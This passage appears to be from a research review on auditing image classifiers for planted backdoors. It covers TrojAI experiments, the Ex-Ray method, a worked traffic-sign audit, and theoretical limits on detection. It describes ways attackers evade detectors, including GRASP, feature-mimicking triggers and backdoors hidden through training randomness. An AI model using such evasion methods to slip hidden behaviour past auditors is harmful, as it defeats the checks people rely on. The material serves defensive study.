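In TrojAI, flagging a clean network counted as a false positive even if the detector had found a real weakness. To learn how often this happened, Reese and colleagues first picked out the clean networks that at least half of the teams had misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in the nine rounds that had enough of them to study, though not all of those rounds used images. The misclassified networks had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean networks, but not in every round, and being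 hard to classify doesn't prove that a network has a weakness.

The team then looked directly for weaknesses in the traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11. The pictures were 256 pixels square and showed a sign against a photographic background. The team optimised patches in six settings. In three, the patch was in the top right corner of the picture and measured 48, 32 or 16 pixels. In the other three, it was on the sign and covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of it. Only the smallest patches on signs closely matched the polygons that the TrojAI testers had planted. In each setting, the team made five patches per network from different random seeds, choosing the source class at random each time.

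Large corner patches worked consistently well on both clean and backdoored networks, probably because the networks classified the patch as if it were the main sign. Small corner patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small and medium patches placed on the signs themselves worked unusually well on some of the backdoored networks, but not on any clean network.

Reese and colleagues examined the small sign patches that succeeded more than 80% of the time on backdoored networks. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to its planted target class. When the source class had no planted trigger, 18% still led to a class that a planted trigger used. Most of the patches that reproduced a planted relabelling looked like the original polygon, but one reproduced the effect of a colour filter.

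The team then set aside every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar success rates on clean and backdoored networks in all six settings, which suggests that the backdoors hadn't made the networks more vulnerable in general. An auditor can't repeat this step because it requires knowing the planted triggers' source and target classes.

Reese and colleagues conclude that these networks have natural weaknesses, but that these are less severe than the planted triggers, which nearly always worked. Tao and colleagues found much stronger natural patches. Round 11's networks had some adversarial training, and their patches had to work in simulated rain and fog, which may explain the difference.

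The team also replaced the optimised patches with black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs. In the corner, black squares and noise had no effect at any size. On the sign, black squares worked better than noise or unfamiliar signs, and some small ones had fairly high success rates. Covering part of a sign can apparently be enough to change the classifier's answer, so an auditor who tests a sticker should also test a plain one.

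### A score for changes that happen by themselves

Some natural weaknesses don't involve a patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base so that the classifier labels the base as a school. The army would be deliberately exploiting a shortcut in a network that nobody had tampered with.

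They propose a causal score for finding such shortcuts. Let $M$ be 1 when the classifier makes a mistake and 0 otherwise, $Y$ the true class, and $Z$ some attribute of the picture, such as the time of day. The effect of changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid Z=z, Y=y] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid Z=z', Y=y],$$

which is the difference in error rate between two groups of pictures from the same class. Reading this as a causal effect requires the attributes to be independent of the class and of one another. Small groups can differ by chance, so the team divides the difference by its expected random variation:

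$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates of two groups with $n$ and $n'$ pictures, and $p^*$ is their combined error rate. If a classifier misclassifies 160 of 400 morning pictures and 400 of 1,600 other pictures, the error rates are 40% and 25%, and $S$ is about 6. With a tenth as many pictures and the same error rates, $S$ is about 1.9. The classifier's overall vulnerability score is the largest $S$ across all classes and attribute changes.

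The team tried this on a classifier with 67% accuracy that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 classes, such as airports and hospitals. They tested time of day, month, cloud cover and map zone (a strip of longitude). For each attribute, they chose the division that gave the most extreme score. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a significantly different error rate from the rest (score −14.3), and pictures from zones 36 to 40 had significantly fewer errors than pictures from elsewhere (score −15.5).

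Choosing the best of several hundred time windows inflates the score, but is unlikely to raise it from zero to 14. The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Satellites may photograph one region mostly in the morning, and military bases in that region may look different from bases elsewhere, in which case the hour isn't the cause of the errors. The size of $S$ also depends on the number of pictures, so a small difference in a large dataset can produce a very high score. An attacker can't move a base to another map zone, so the football pitch is a better candidate for a real exploit, but the test didn't cover it. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and leave open whether networks with high scores cause more false alarms.

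### What Ex-Ray compares

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) tries to tell planted triggers from natural shortcuts by checking whether a trigger uses features that already distinguish the two classes being confused. The paper describes a clean ImageNet network that labels 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels appears in the corner. The patch resembles a junco's eye and beak, which already help distinguish the two birds. A planted purple polygon would probably have little in common with either bird.

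The method needs a trigger found by some other search, along with a few clean images of the source class $V$ and the target class $T$. Like FeatureRE, it splits the network at its internal features into a front part $g$ and a back part $h$. It then looks for the smallest mask $M$ over the features that satisfies

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V) + M\odot g(x_T)\big) = T,$$
$$h\big(M\odot g(x_V) + (1-M)\odot g(x_T)\big) = V.$$

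Copying the masked features from the target image to the source image must change the label to $T$, and copying them the other way must change it to $V$. Both directions matter because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the source class as well as by adding features of the target class.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes. It computes another, $M_2$, from source images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

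$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big).$$

In an invented network with five internal features, suppose the mask $M_1$ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2). If a trigger's mask is (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0.1, 0), the overlap is 1.6 out of the smaller mask's total of 1.7, or 94%, so the trigger looks natural. If another trigger's mask is (0, 0.1, 1, 0.9, 0), the overlap is only 0.1 out of 2, or 5%, so that trigger looks planted. A second check tests whether each mask can replace the other, in case different masks do the same job.

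Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to ABS, a scanner that uses the behaviour of internal units to guide its search for triggers. The table shows how many networks ABS flagged with and without Ex-Ray in some of their tests.

| Networks tested | Backdoored ones flagged, before → after | Clean ones flagged, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 2, polygons (276 backdoored, 552 clean) | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71.0% → 88.3% |
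| TrojAI Round 3, filters (252 backdoored, 504 clean) | 213 → 149 | 334 → 39 | 52.8% → 81.2% |
| TrojAI Round 4, polygons (143 backdoored, 504 clean) | 137 → 105 | 355 → 53 | 44.2% → 85.9% |
| ImageNet, patches (7 backdoored, 17 clean) | 7 → 7 | 7 → 0 | 70.8% → 100% |

Across the TrojAI tests and the ImageNet test, Ex-Ray removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms and raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points, but it also dismissed up to 30% of the correct detections. The gains are large partly because Liu and colleagues let ABS search for large triggers, which produces many false alarms. In the Round 4 test, calling every network clean would have been 78% accurate. The results on TrojAI's hidden test networks are more convincing, with Ex-Ray raising the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4.

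Ex-Ray misclassified the planted trigger in one backdoored network as natural because the trigger was a red polygon and the two classes of sign differed mainly in having red or white borders. It made the opposite mistake on a clean network with two nearly identical signs. Almost any small disturbance could turn one sign into the other, and the disturbance ABS found was unrelated to the real differences between them.

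Ex-Ray's result also depends on where the clean images come from. A network may have learned from a supplier's photographs to associate pencils with chairs. If the auditor's own photographs of chairs contain no pencils, the pencil won't be among the features that separate chairs from tables, and Ex-Ray may well report a planted trigger.

An attacker can also train a network so that the trigger produces internal features like those of the target class. Liu and colleagues tested this attack, and in the strongest version that still left a working network, they could detect the backdoor only by wrongly flagging 65% of the clean networks. The attack reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%.

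Repairing a network may also help show whether a trigger was planted. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored networks to ignore the triggers found in them, then searched again. The average size of the smallest working trigger grew from 19 to 97 in the backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones. Planted rules may be easier to remove because the network's other classifications don't depend on them, though ten networks are too few to set a threshold.

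### What each kind of evidence supports

A trigger's strength shows how serious the weakness is. It also suggests planting if no trigger of the same size works as well on similar clean networks. But an auditor who called every trigger above 80% planted would wrongly flag the 22-pixel patch on the clean ImageNet classifier. They would also miss the object triggers that Casper's group planted, which worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

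A trigger is specific if it sends a particular source class to a particular target class and similar patterns don't have the same effect. A one-to-one backdoor planted by an attacker would fit this description, and the 73% figure from TrojAI shows that the strongest patches often reveal the attacker's relabelling. But the junco patch is also specific, and nobody planted it. An attacker can also choose a backdoor that affects every class, so a lack of specificity doesn't rule out a backdoor.

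If the same trigger works on independently trained clean networks, the cause is probably something in their shared data. Tao and colleagues generated triggers from three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on classifiers with different designs. Most still worked more than 70% of the time. This test assumes that the comparison networks are clean. If someone poisoned a public dataset before it was downloaded, every network trained on it would have the backdoor. A natural weakness may also fail to appear in other networks. One of Tao and colleagues' triggers worked only about half the time on three of the other networks, and a shortcut learned from a supplier's private photographs may be missing from every network the auditor can train.

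If the suspected feature appears in clean data, mostly in images of the target class, this suggests that the network could have learned it without an attacker's help. But an attacker may choose such a feature for that reason, as with the hats. The feature's absence from clean data doesn't prove much either. The 22-pixel patch, for example, was produced by optimisation and could work without appearing in any training photograph.

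Training records can show where the data came from, who changed them and whether the supplier's account is consistent. A complete record that reproduces the delivered weights rules out many simple kinds of tampering. But the data may already have been poisoned, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that an attacker can follow the prescribed training procedure and still plant a backdoor by manipulating its random numbers.

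Poisoned training examples are usually the best evidence of a planted trigger. Hundreds of images with the same pasted mark and the same wrong label are hard to explain as a coincidence. In a clean-label attack, though, the labels are correct. If a network has learned to associate hats with the label "cat", an investigator might find the training images of cats in hats behind this association, but would still need to know whether someone pasted the hats on, and why.

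### From a patch on a stop sign to a culprit

Suppose a city buys a traffic-sign classifier, and its auditor's search finds a small yellow square that makes the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs. The auditor pastes the square onto 200 new photographs of stop signs, and the classifier mislabels 184 of them (92%) as speed-limit signs. A black square of the same size in the same place causes only nine such errors. The classifier therefore has a weakness that covering part of the sign doesn't fully explain, which already gives the city good reason not to use it.

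Next, the auditor tries the yellow square on the other kinds of sign, and it changes almost none of their labels. Ex-Ray finds little overlap between the features the square changes and those that separate stop signs from speed-limit signs. Both results fit a planted one-to-one backdoor, but a natural weakness could produce them too.

The auditor then trains 20 clean classifiers of the same design on public road-sign data. The yellow square doesn't work on any of them, and the same search finds no other patch of that size with a success rate near 92%. With no such case in 20 networks, the true rate among clean ones could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Suppose the auditor initially put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and that 70% of backdoored networks would have such a patch. If 14% of clean networks would too, finding one is five times as likely with a backdoor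 as without, which raises the probability of a backdoor only to about 5%. With 300 clean networks and still no such case, the upper limit falls to about 1%, and the probability at that rate rises to about 41%. Both estimates assume that the public data contain the same shortcuts as the supplier's.

So the auditor asks for the training data. If the supplier's speed-limit signs often have yellow maintenance stickers on them, the natural explanation becomes much more likely. If the data instead contains 600 stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", the auditor has probably found the source of the rule. This could still be an accident. For example, labelling software might have added yellow marks to unfinished images and given them a default label. In that case the marks should also appear on other kinds of sign. If they appear only on stop signs, and always with the same wrong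 label, deliberate poisoning is by far the better explanation.

That still doesn't identify the supplier as the attacker. The pictures may have passed through a photographer, a labelling company and several employees. If the labelling company's copy has no yellow squares and the supplier's copy does, someone probably added the squares after the labelling company delivered the pictures. The supplier's access logs may then show which account changed the files, and the investigators would have to find out who was using it.

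## What theory says an audit cannot establish

The city's auditor could test the yellow square because a search had found it. If the search had found nothing, the city would have wanted to know how far to trust that result. The simplest case to analyze is an auditor who sends the classifier random probes and waits for one to activate the backdoor.

### How many probes would be enough?

Suppose that each probe activates the backdoor with probability $p$, independently of the others. One probe misses with probability $1-p$, so $n$ probes all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident of at least one hit, the auditor needs this to be 0.05 or less, which means

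$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works for small $p$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. If $p$ is one in a million, the auditor needs about three million probes.

An auditor who sends three million random probes without activating a backdoor can conclude, with 95% confidence, that such probes would activate one less than about once in a million tries. This gives little assurance against an attacker who knows the trigger and so doesn't have to try inputs at random.

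For many triggers, $p$ is far below one in a million. A 3-by-3 black-and-white patch in a known position has only 512 possible patterns, so about 1,500 random ones would be enough to find a trigger. In full colour, the same nine pixels have 27 colour values with 256 levels each, or about $10^{65}$ patterns. If the network responds to exactly one of them, random probing has almost no chance of finding it.

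Real networks usually respond to a wider range of patterns, as Qiao's group found with their CIFAR-10 network. Suppose each of the 27 values only has to fall in the correct half of its range. Then $p$ is $1/2^{27}$, or about one in 134 million, and 400 million probes would be enough. Gradients help much more, because the auditor can use them to adjust all 27 values at once. A few hundred steps may replace hundreds of millions of guesses.

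This help disappears if a nearly correct trigger has no more effect than a wrong one. The gradients then contain no information about where the real trigger is, so the auditor has to guess again.

Attackers can make backdoors harder to detect. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a technique that evades gradient-based searches by changing how quickly a network's output varies around triggered images, while keeping the backdoor working. They also report that attackers can train an object detector to respond only to a very specific patch. On such models, one of the best TrojAI searches often recovered patches that worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Adversarial patches can work more than 50% of the time on clean detectors, so an auditor may not be able to tell whether a recovered patch is a backdoor trigger or an ordinary adversarial patch.

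### Which triggers change the task most

Reese and colleagues also present a theorem about which backdoors should be easy to detect. They treat a classifier's task as a probability distribution over image-label pairs. The clean task pairs ordinary images with correct labels, and the backdoor task adds images that contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label.

The distance $d$ between the tasks is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of pairs. It is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If $d$ is 0.01 and a single pair is equally likely to come from either task, the best guess about which task it came from is right 50.5% of the time.

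Four quantities control this distance:

- $\Pr(B)$ is the share of ordinary images on which the trigger works.
- $\beta$ compares how often triggered images occur in the backdoor task with how often their untriggered versions occur in ordinary data. It rises with the number of poisoned training images.
- $\kappa$ is how many times more common the untriggered versions are than the triggered ones in ordinary data. For the lit corner pixel it is enormous, because ordinary MNIST digits never have one.
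- $\Delta$, which lies between 0 and 1, is how much the two tasks differ on the triggered images themselves, mainly in their labels.

If triggered images are at least as common in the backdoor task as in ordinary data, then

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z} - \frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B) \;\leq\; d \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{Z}\,\Pr(B),$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the backdoor task's probabilities add up to 1.

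Consider an example with ten equally common classes, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1{,}000$. If the trigger works on one source class, $\Pr(B)$ is 0.1 and the distance is about 0.01. If it works on all nine classes other than the target, the distance is about 0.08. If the one-class trigger is instead a fairly common object, so that $\kappa$ is only 10, the lower limit is $0.01\Delta$, which is 0.002 when $\Delta$ is 0.2.

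A backdoor should therefore be easiest to distinguish when its trigger works on many images, is common in the poisoned data but rare elsewhere, and changes the output drastically. The theorem also covers imperfectly trained networks. If near-miss triggers also activate the backdoor, $\Pr(B)$ goes up, which increases the distance. The same tolerance helps a gradient search. If the backdoor changes the network's answers on some untriggered images, $\beta$ goes up.

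In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), an earlier version of this analysis, Tang, Wang and colleagues explain why distance should matter to a detector. Trigger searches look for inputs to which backdoored and clean networks respond differently. For a given trigger at the lowest poisoning level they consider, the two networks' probabilities for the target class on triggered images differ on average by at most an amount proportional to the distance. They derive a similar upper limit for tests that compare internal features.

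Their result for weights is weaker. It gives a lower bound on how much the two networks' weights must differ, and this bound shrinks as the distance shrinks. The actual difference could still be large, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that a test of the weights will fail.

Tang and colleagues also tested six detectors on 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored networks. On balanced sets, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the detectors classified 92% to 100% of networks correctly when the backdoor was a BadNets patch. They classified only 49% to 65% correctly when the attacker had trained the network to keep the distance small. This drop fits the theory well, although other properties of the small-distance backdoors may have contributed.

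Their definition of a backdoor also requires that a clean network would not give the altered image the target label. This excludes pasting a tennis ball onto a photograph to get the answer "tennis ball". But an auditor who has no clean version of the suspect network can't check this condition.

A small distance doesn't make a backdoor undetectable either. The distance is small when a lit pixel affects only one digit in ten, yet Neural Cleanse found such a backdoor by searching each pair of classes. An auditor can search for inputs on which two tasks differ instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. Proving that no practical search would succeed requires a different kind of argument, which cryptographers have supplied.

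### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* compares a backdoored classifier with one that an honest trainer would have produced by the same procedure. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two apart. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs show that a successful test would also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

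Black-box undetectability means that auditors cannot detect the backdoor even if they can submit any input and see the output. The paper's version is especially strong because, without the attacker's secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Someone with the key can control the label of any input by slightly changing that input.

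White-box undetectability applies to auditors who have a complete description of the network, including every weight. The paper proves it for two simple kinds of network.

| Guarantee | Classifiers covered | Mathematical assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any classifier, whatever the training procedure | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
| White-box | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
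| White-box | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard |

In both white-box cases, the trainer chooses the hidden layer at random and then fits only the output weights. The guarantee holds even if the attacker shows the auditor the training data and the random numbers.

If an efficient test wrongly flags 2% of honestly trained networks of one of these kinds, it must also flag almost exactly 2% of the backdoored ones, so its result is no evidence either way. This applies to every efficient test, including any not yet invented.

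The black-box construction's mechanism is visible in the weights. An auditor with white-box access might notice something strange in the network, but still couldn't produce an image that activates the backdoor, even after seeing altered inputs next to their originals. The white-box constructions hide the mechanism from such an auditor, but anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out how to alter others, so a single recorded attack could expose the secret.

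The result also limits what a test for adversarial perturbations can certify. Even if a training method always produced networks robust to such perturbations, an attacker could build a network that has an adversarial example close to every input and that no efficient test could distinguish from the robust ones.

### Must a detector know the attacker?

The cryptographic proofs depend on limits to the auditor's computing time. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) remove those limits in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* and ask whether one detector could work against every attacker.

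In their model, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$. The attacker replaces a fraction $\gamma$ of them, on average, with examples from another distribution $P_b$. The detector receives the trained network and some clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker poisoned the training data. Its error rate, which would be 50% if it guessed, must stay below a chosen limit for every allowed pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$.

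Pichler and colleagues then make the detector's job easier by giving it the whole training set and exact knowledge of $P_0$. They also require $P_0$ and $P_b$ to overlap very little. If there are infinitely many possible examples, the detector still can't guarantee anything better than 50%. If there are finitely many, the training set must be at least roughly as large as the square root of the number of possible examples. For an error rate of 10%, that means at least $10^{942}$ training examples for images the size of MNIST digits, and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10. The minimum is realistic only for very small tables of data, such as the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where it is about ten.

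An invented example helps explain the square root. Suppose every possible picture is equally likely in clean data, and the attacker draws poisoned pictures from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Any poisoned picture could also appear in clean data, so only repeated pictures could reveal the attack. As in the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of pictures in the secret set.

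Knowing what the attacker did can make a hopeless detection problem easy. A detector that was also given the secret set could count how many training pictures belonged to it. If the attacker replaced a tenth of the data, 50 training examples would be enough for an error rate below 3%.

The example also shows why the enormous numbers have little bearing on real photographs. If every arrangement of pixels were equally likely, nearly every clean picture would look like static. Photographs of traffic signs have far more structure, and a yellow square on a stop sign stands out. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in particular situations. They conclude that every detector needs assumptions about the data or the attack, much as Khaddaj's group argued about poisoned training sets.

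They also prove that if a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise unfamiliar data about as well as possible, it performs almost as well without knowing $P_b$ as it would if it knew it. However, this detector has access to the training set, which someone auditing a finished network usually doesn't.

### When defence is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier problem than auditing a whole classifier. Their defender sees one particular input and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. The game has four steps:

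1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original two-class function $f$.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives $x^*$ a different label but agrees with $f$ on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

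The order of the steps matters. Suppose the attacker could see the trigger before choosing $f$, and that each function outputs 1 for a single special input and 0 for everything else. The attacker could make $x^*$ the special input of the original function and pick another at random for the backdoored function. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one special input somewhere else, and could only guess which version it was, because a function's behaviour doesn't show which version came first.

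With a random trigger, the defender can do much better. If computing time is unlimited, the highest confidence the defender can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

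The defender reaches this limit by learning replacements for the suspect function. They label a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, use the sample to predict the label of the input they are checking, and repeat this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the suspect function, they reject the input. With samples of 1,000 inputs and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, about one sample in 1,000 contains an input whose label the backdoor changed. The backdoor doesn't affect predictions from the other samples, which are wrong at most about 1% of the time if the VC dimension is 10.

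An ordinary image classifier has millions of weights, and a neural network's VC dimension generally grows with that number, so at $\varepsilon$ of one in a million the formula guarantees nothing better than guessing. The learning method used in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast learning method does, but also prove that no fast defence works for general circuits of moderate size. This impossibility result assumes that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

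Reading a function's internal structure can be much faster than learning a replacement. A decision tree classifies an input by asking yes-or-no questions, and a random input reaches a given endpoint 20 questions deep about once in a million times. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 gets that deep. A rule that affects very few inputs tends to need a path this long, so the defender can reject any input that follows such a path. This takes one evaluation of the tree, whereas an auditor without the input would need about three million random probes to reach that endpoint.

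Looking for unusual activity inside a function can fail to reveal a backdoor for some functions. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula with a backdoor that affects exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time, so the backdoor input doesn't give any single gate a rare combination. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the unusual part. A detector that looks for unusual activity in individual units of a neural network could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

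The three theories set up the contest differently:

| | *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* | Pichler and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender judges | The whole classifier | The whole classifier | One input |
| Who moves first | The attacker, whose backdoor then defeats every efficient test | The defender, whose method the attacker can exploit | The defender, but the attacker chooses the original function before seeing the trigger |
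| What the defender knows | The outputs, or the entire network in the white-box case | The network and clean examples, or even the whole training set | The function, the suspect input and random examples |
| How the trigger arises | The attacker's key turns any input into a triggered one | The attacker chooses the distribution of poisoned examples | Chance picks an ordinary input |
| Defender's computing time | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited in some results, limited in others |

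The assumption that the trigger is random is the hardest to apply to the city's classifier. An attacker would choose a yellow square because it is easy to stick on a sign, and ordinary photographs would rarely contain one.

### How much of this applies to a real image classifier?

On a pessimistic reading, a city that buys a classifier from a supplier it doesn't trust can never rule out a backdoor. The black-box theorem covers deep image classifiers as well as simple ones, so an auditor who can only submit images cannot rule one out. The white-box proofs cover fewer kinds of classifier, but they only require the attacker to tamper with the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* suggests that the approach could extend to other networks. Detectors that do well on benchmarks have been tested only against the attacks that researchers included.

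The white-box proofs concern networks very unlike a ResNet, which has many layers, all of them trained. The paper presents its white-box result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. It also suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning data leave statistical traces, so they probably don't qualify as undetectable. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training would produce their scrambled circuits, though they think it could produce networks that are hard to interpret in a looser sense.

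How far the cryptographic results apply depends on what the suspected attacker could control. If the city trained the classifier itself on downloaded photographs, an attacker could have altered the photographs but not the training code or the random numbers. The cryptographic results then have little relevance, and a detector's record against poisoned data is a reasonable guide. If the supplier delivered finished weights, it could have used any method to plant a backdoor. A search that finds nothing then shows only that the network probably lacks the kinds of backdoor the search can find.

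None of the theorems undermines a positive finding. The yellow square's effect on stop signs is a real weakness, even if the network has others that the audit missed.

The city can also try to make a hidden backdoor harmless without detecting it. Adding random noise to each image and averaging the answers can neutralise small changes, but the city has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Retraining is less dependable, because any network has an equivalent form that gradient descent leaves unchanged. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which Christiano and colleagues cite, gives methods for recovering accurate labels from a possibly backdoored model without deciding whether it has a backdoor. These methods work for restricted classes of functions, such as those that are nearly linear.

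If the city needs only the supplier's computing power, it can provide the training data, procedure and random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof is also much harder to arrange when the city is paying for the supplier's expertise, because the supplier then designs the procedure that the proof would have to check.
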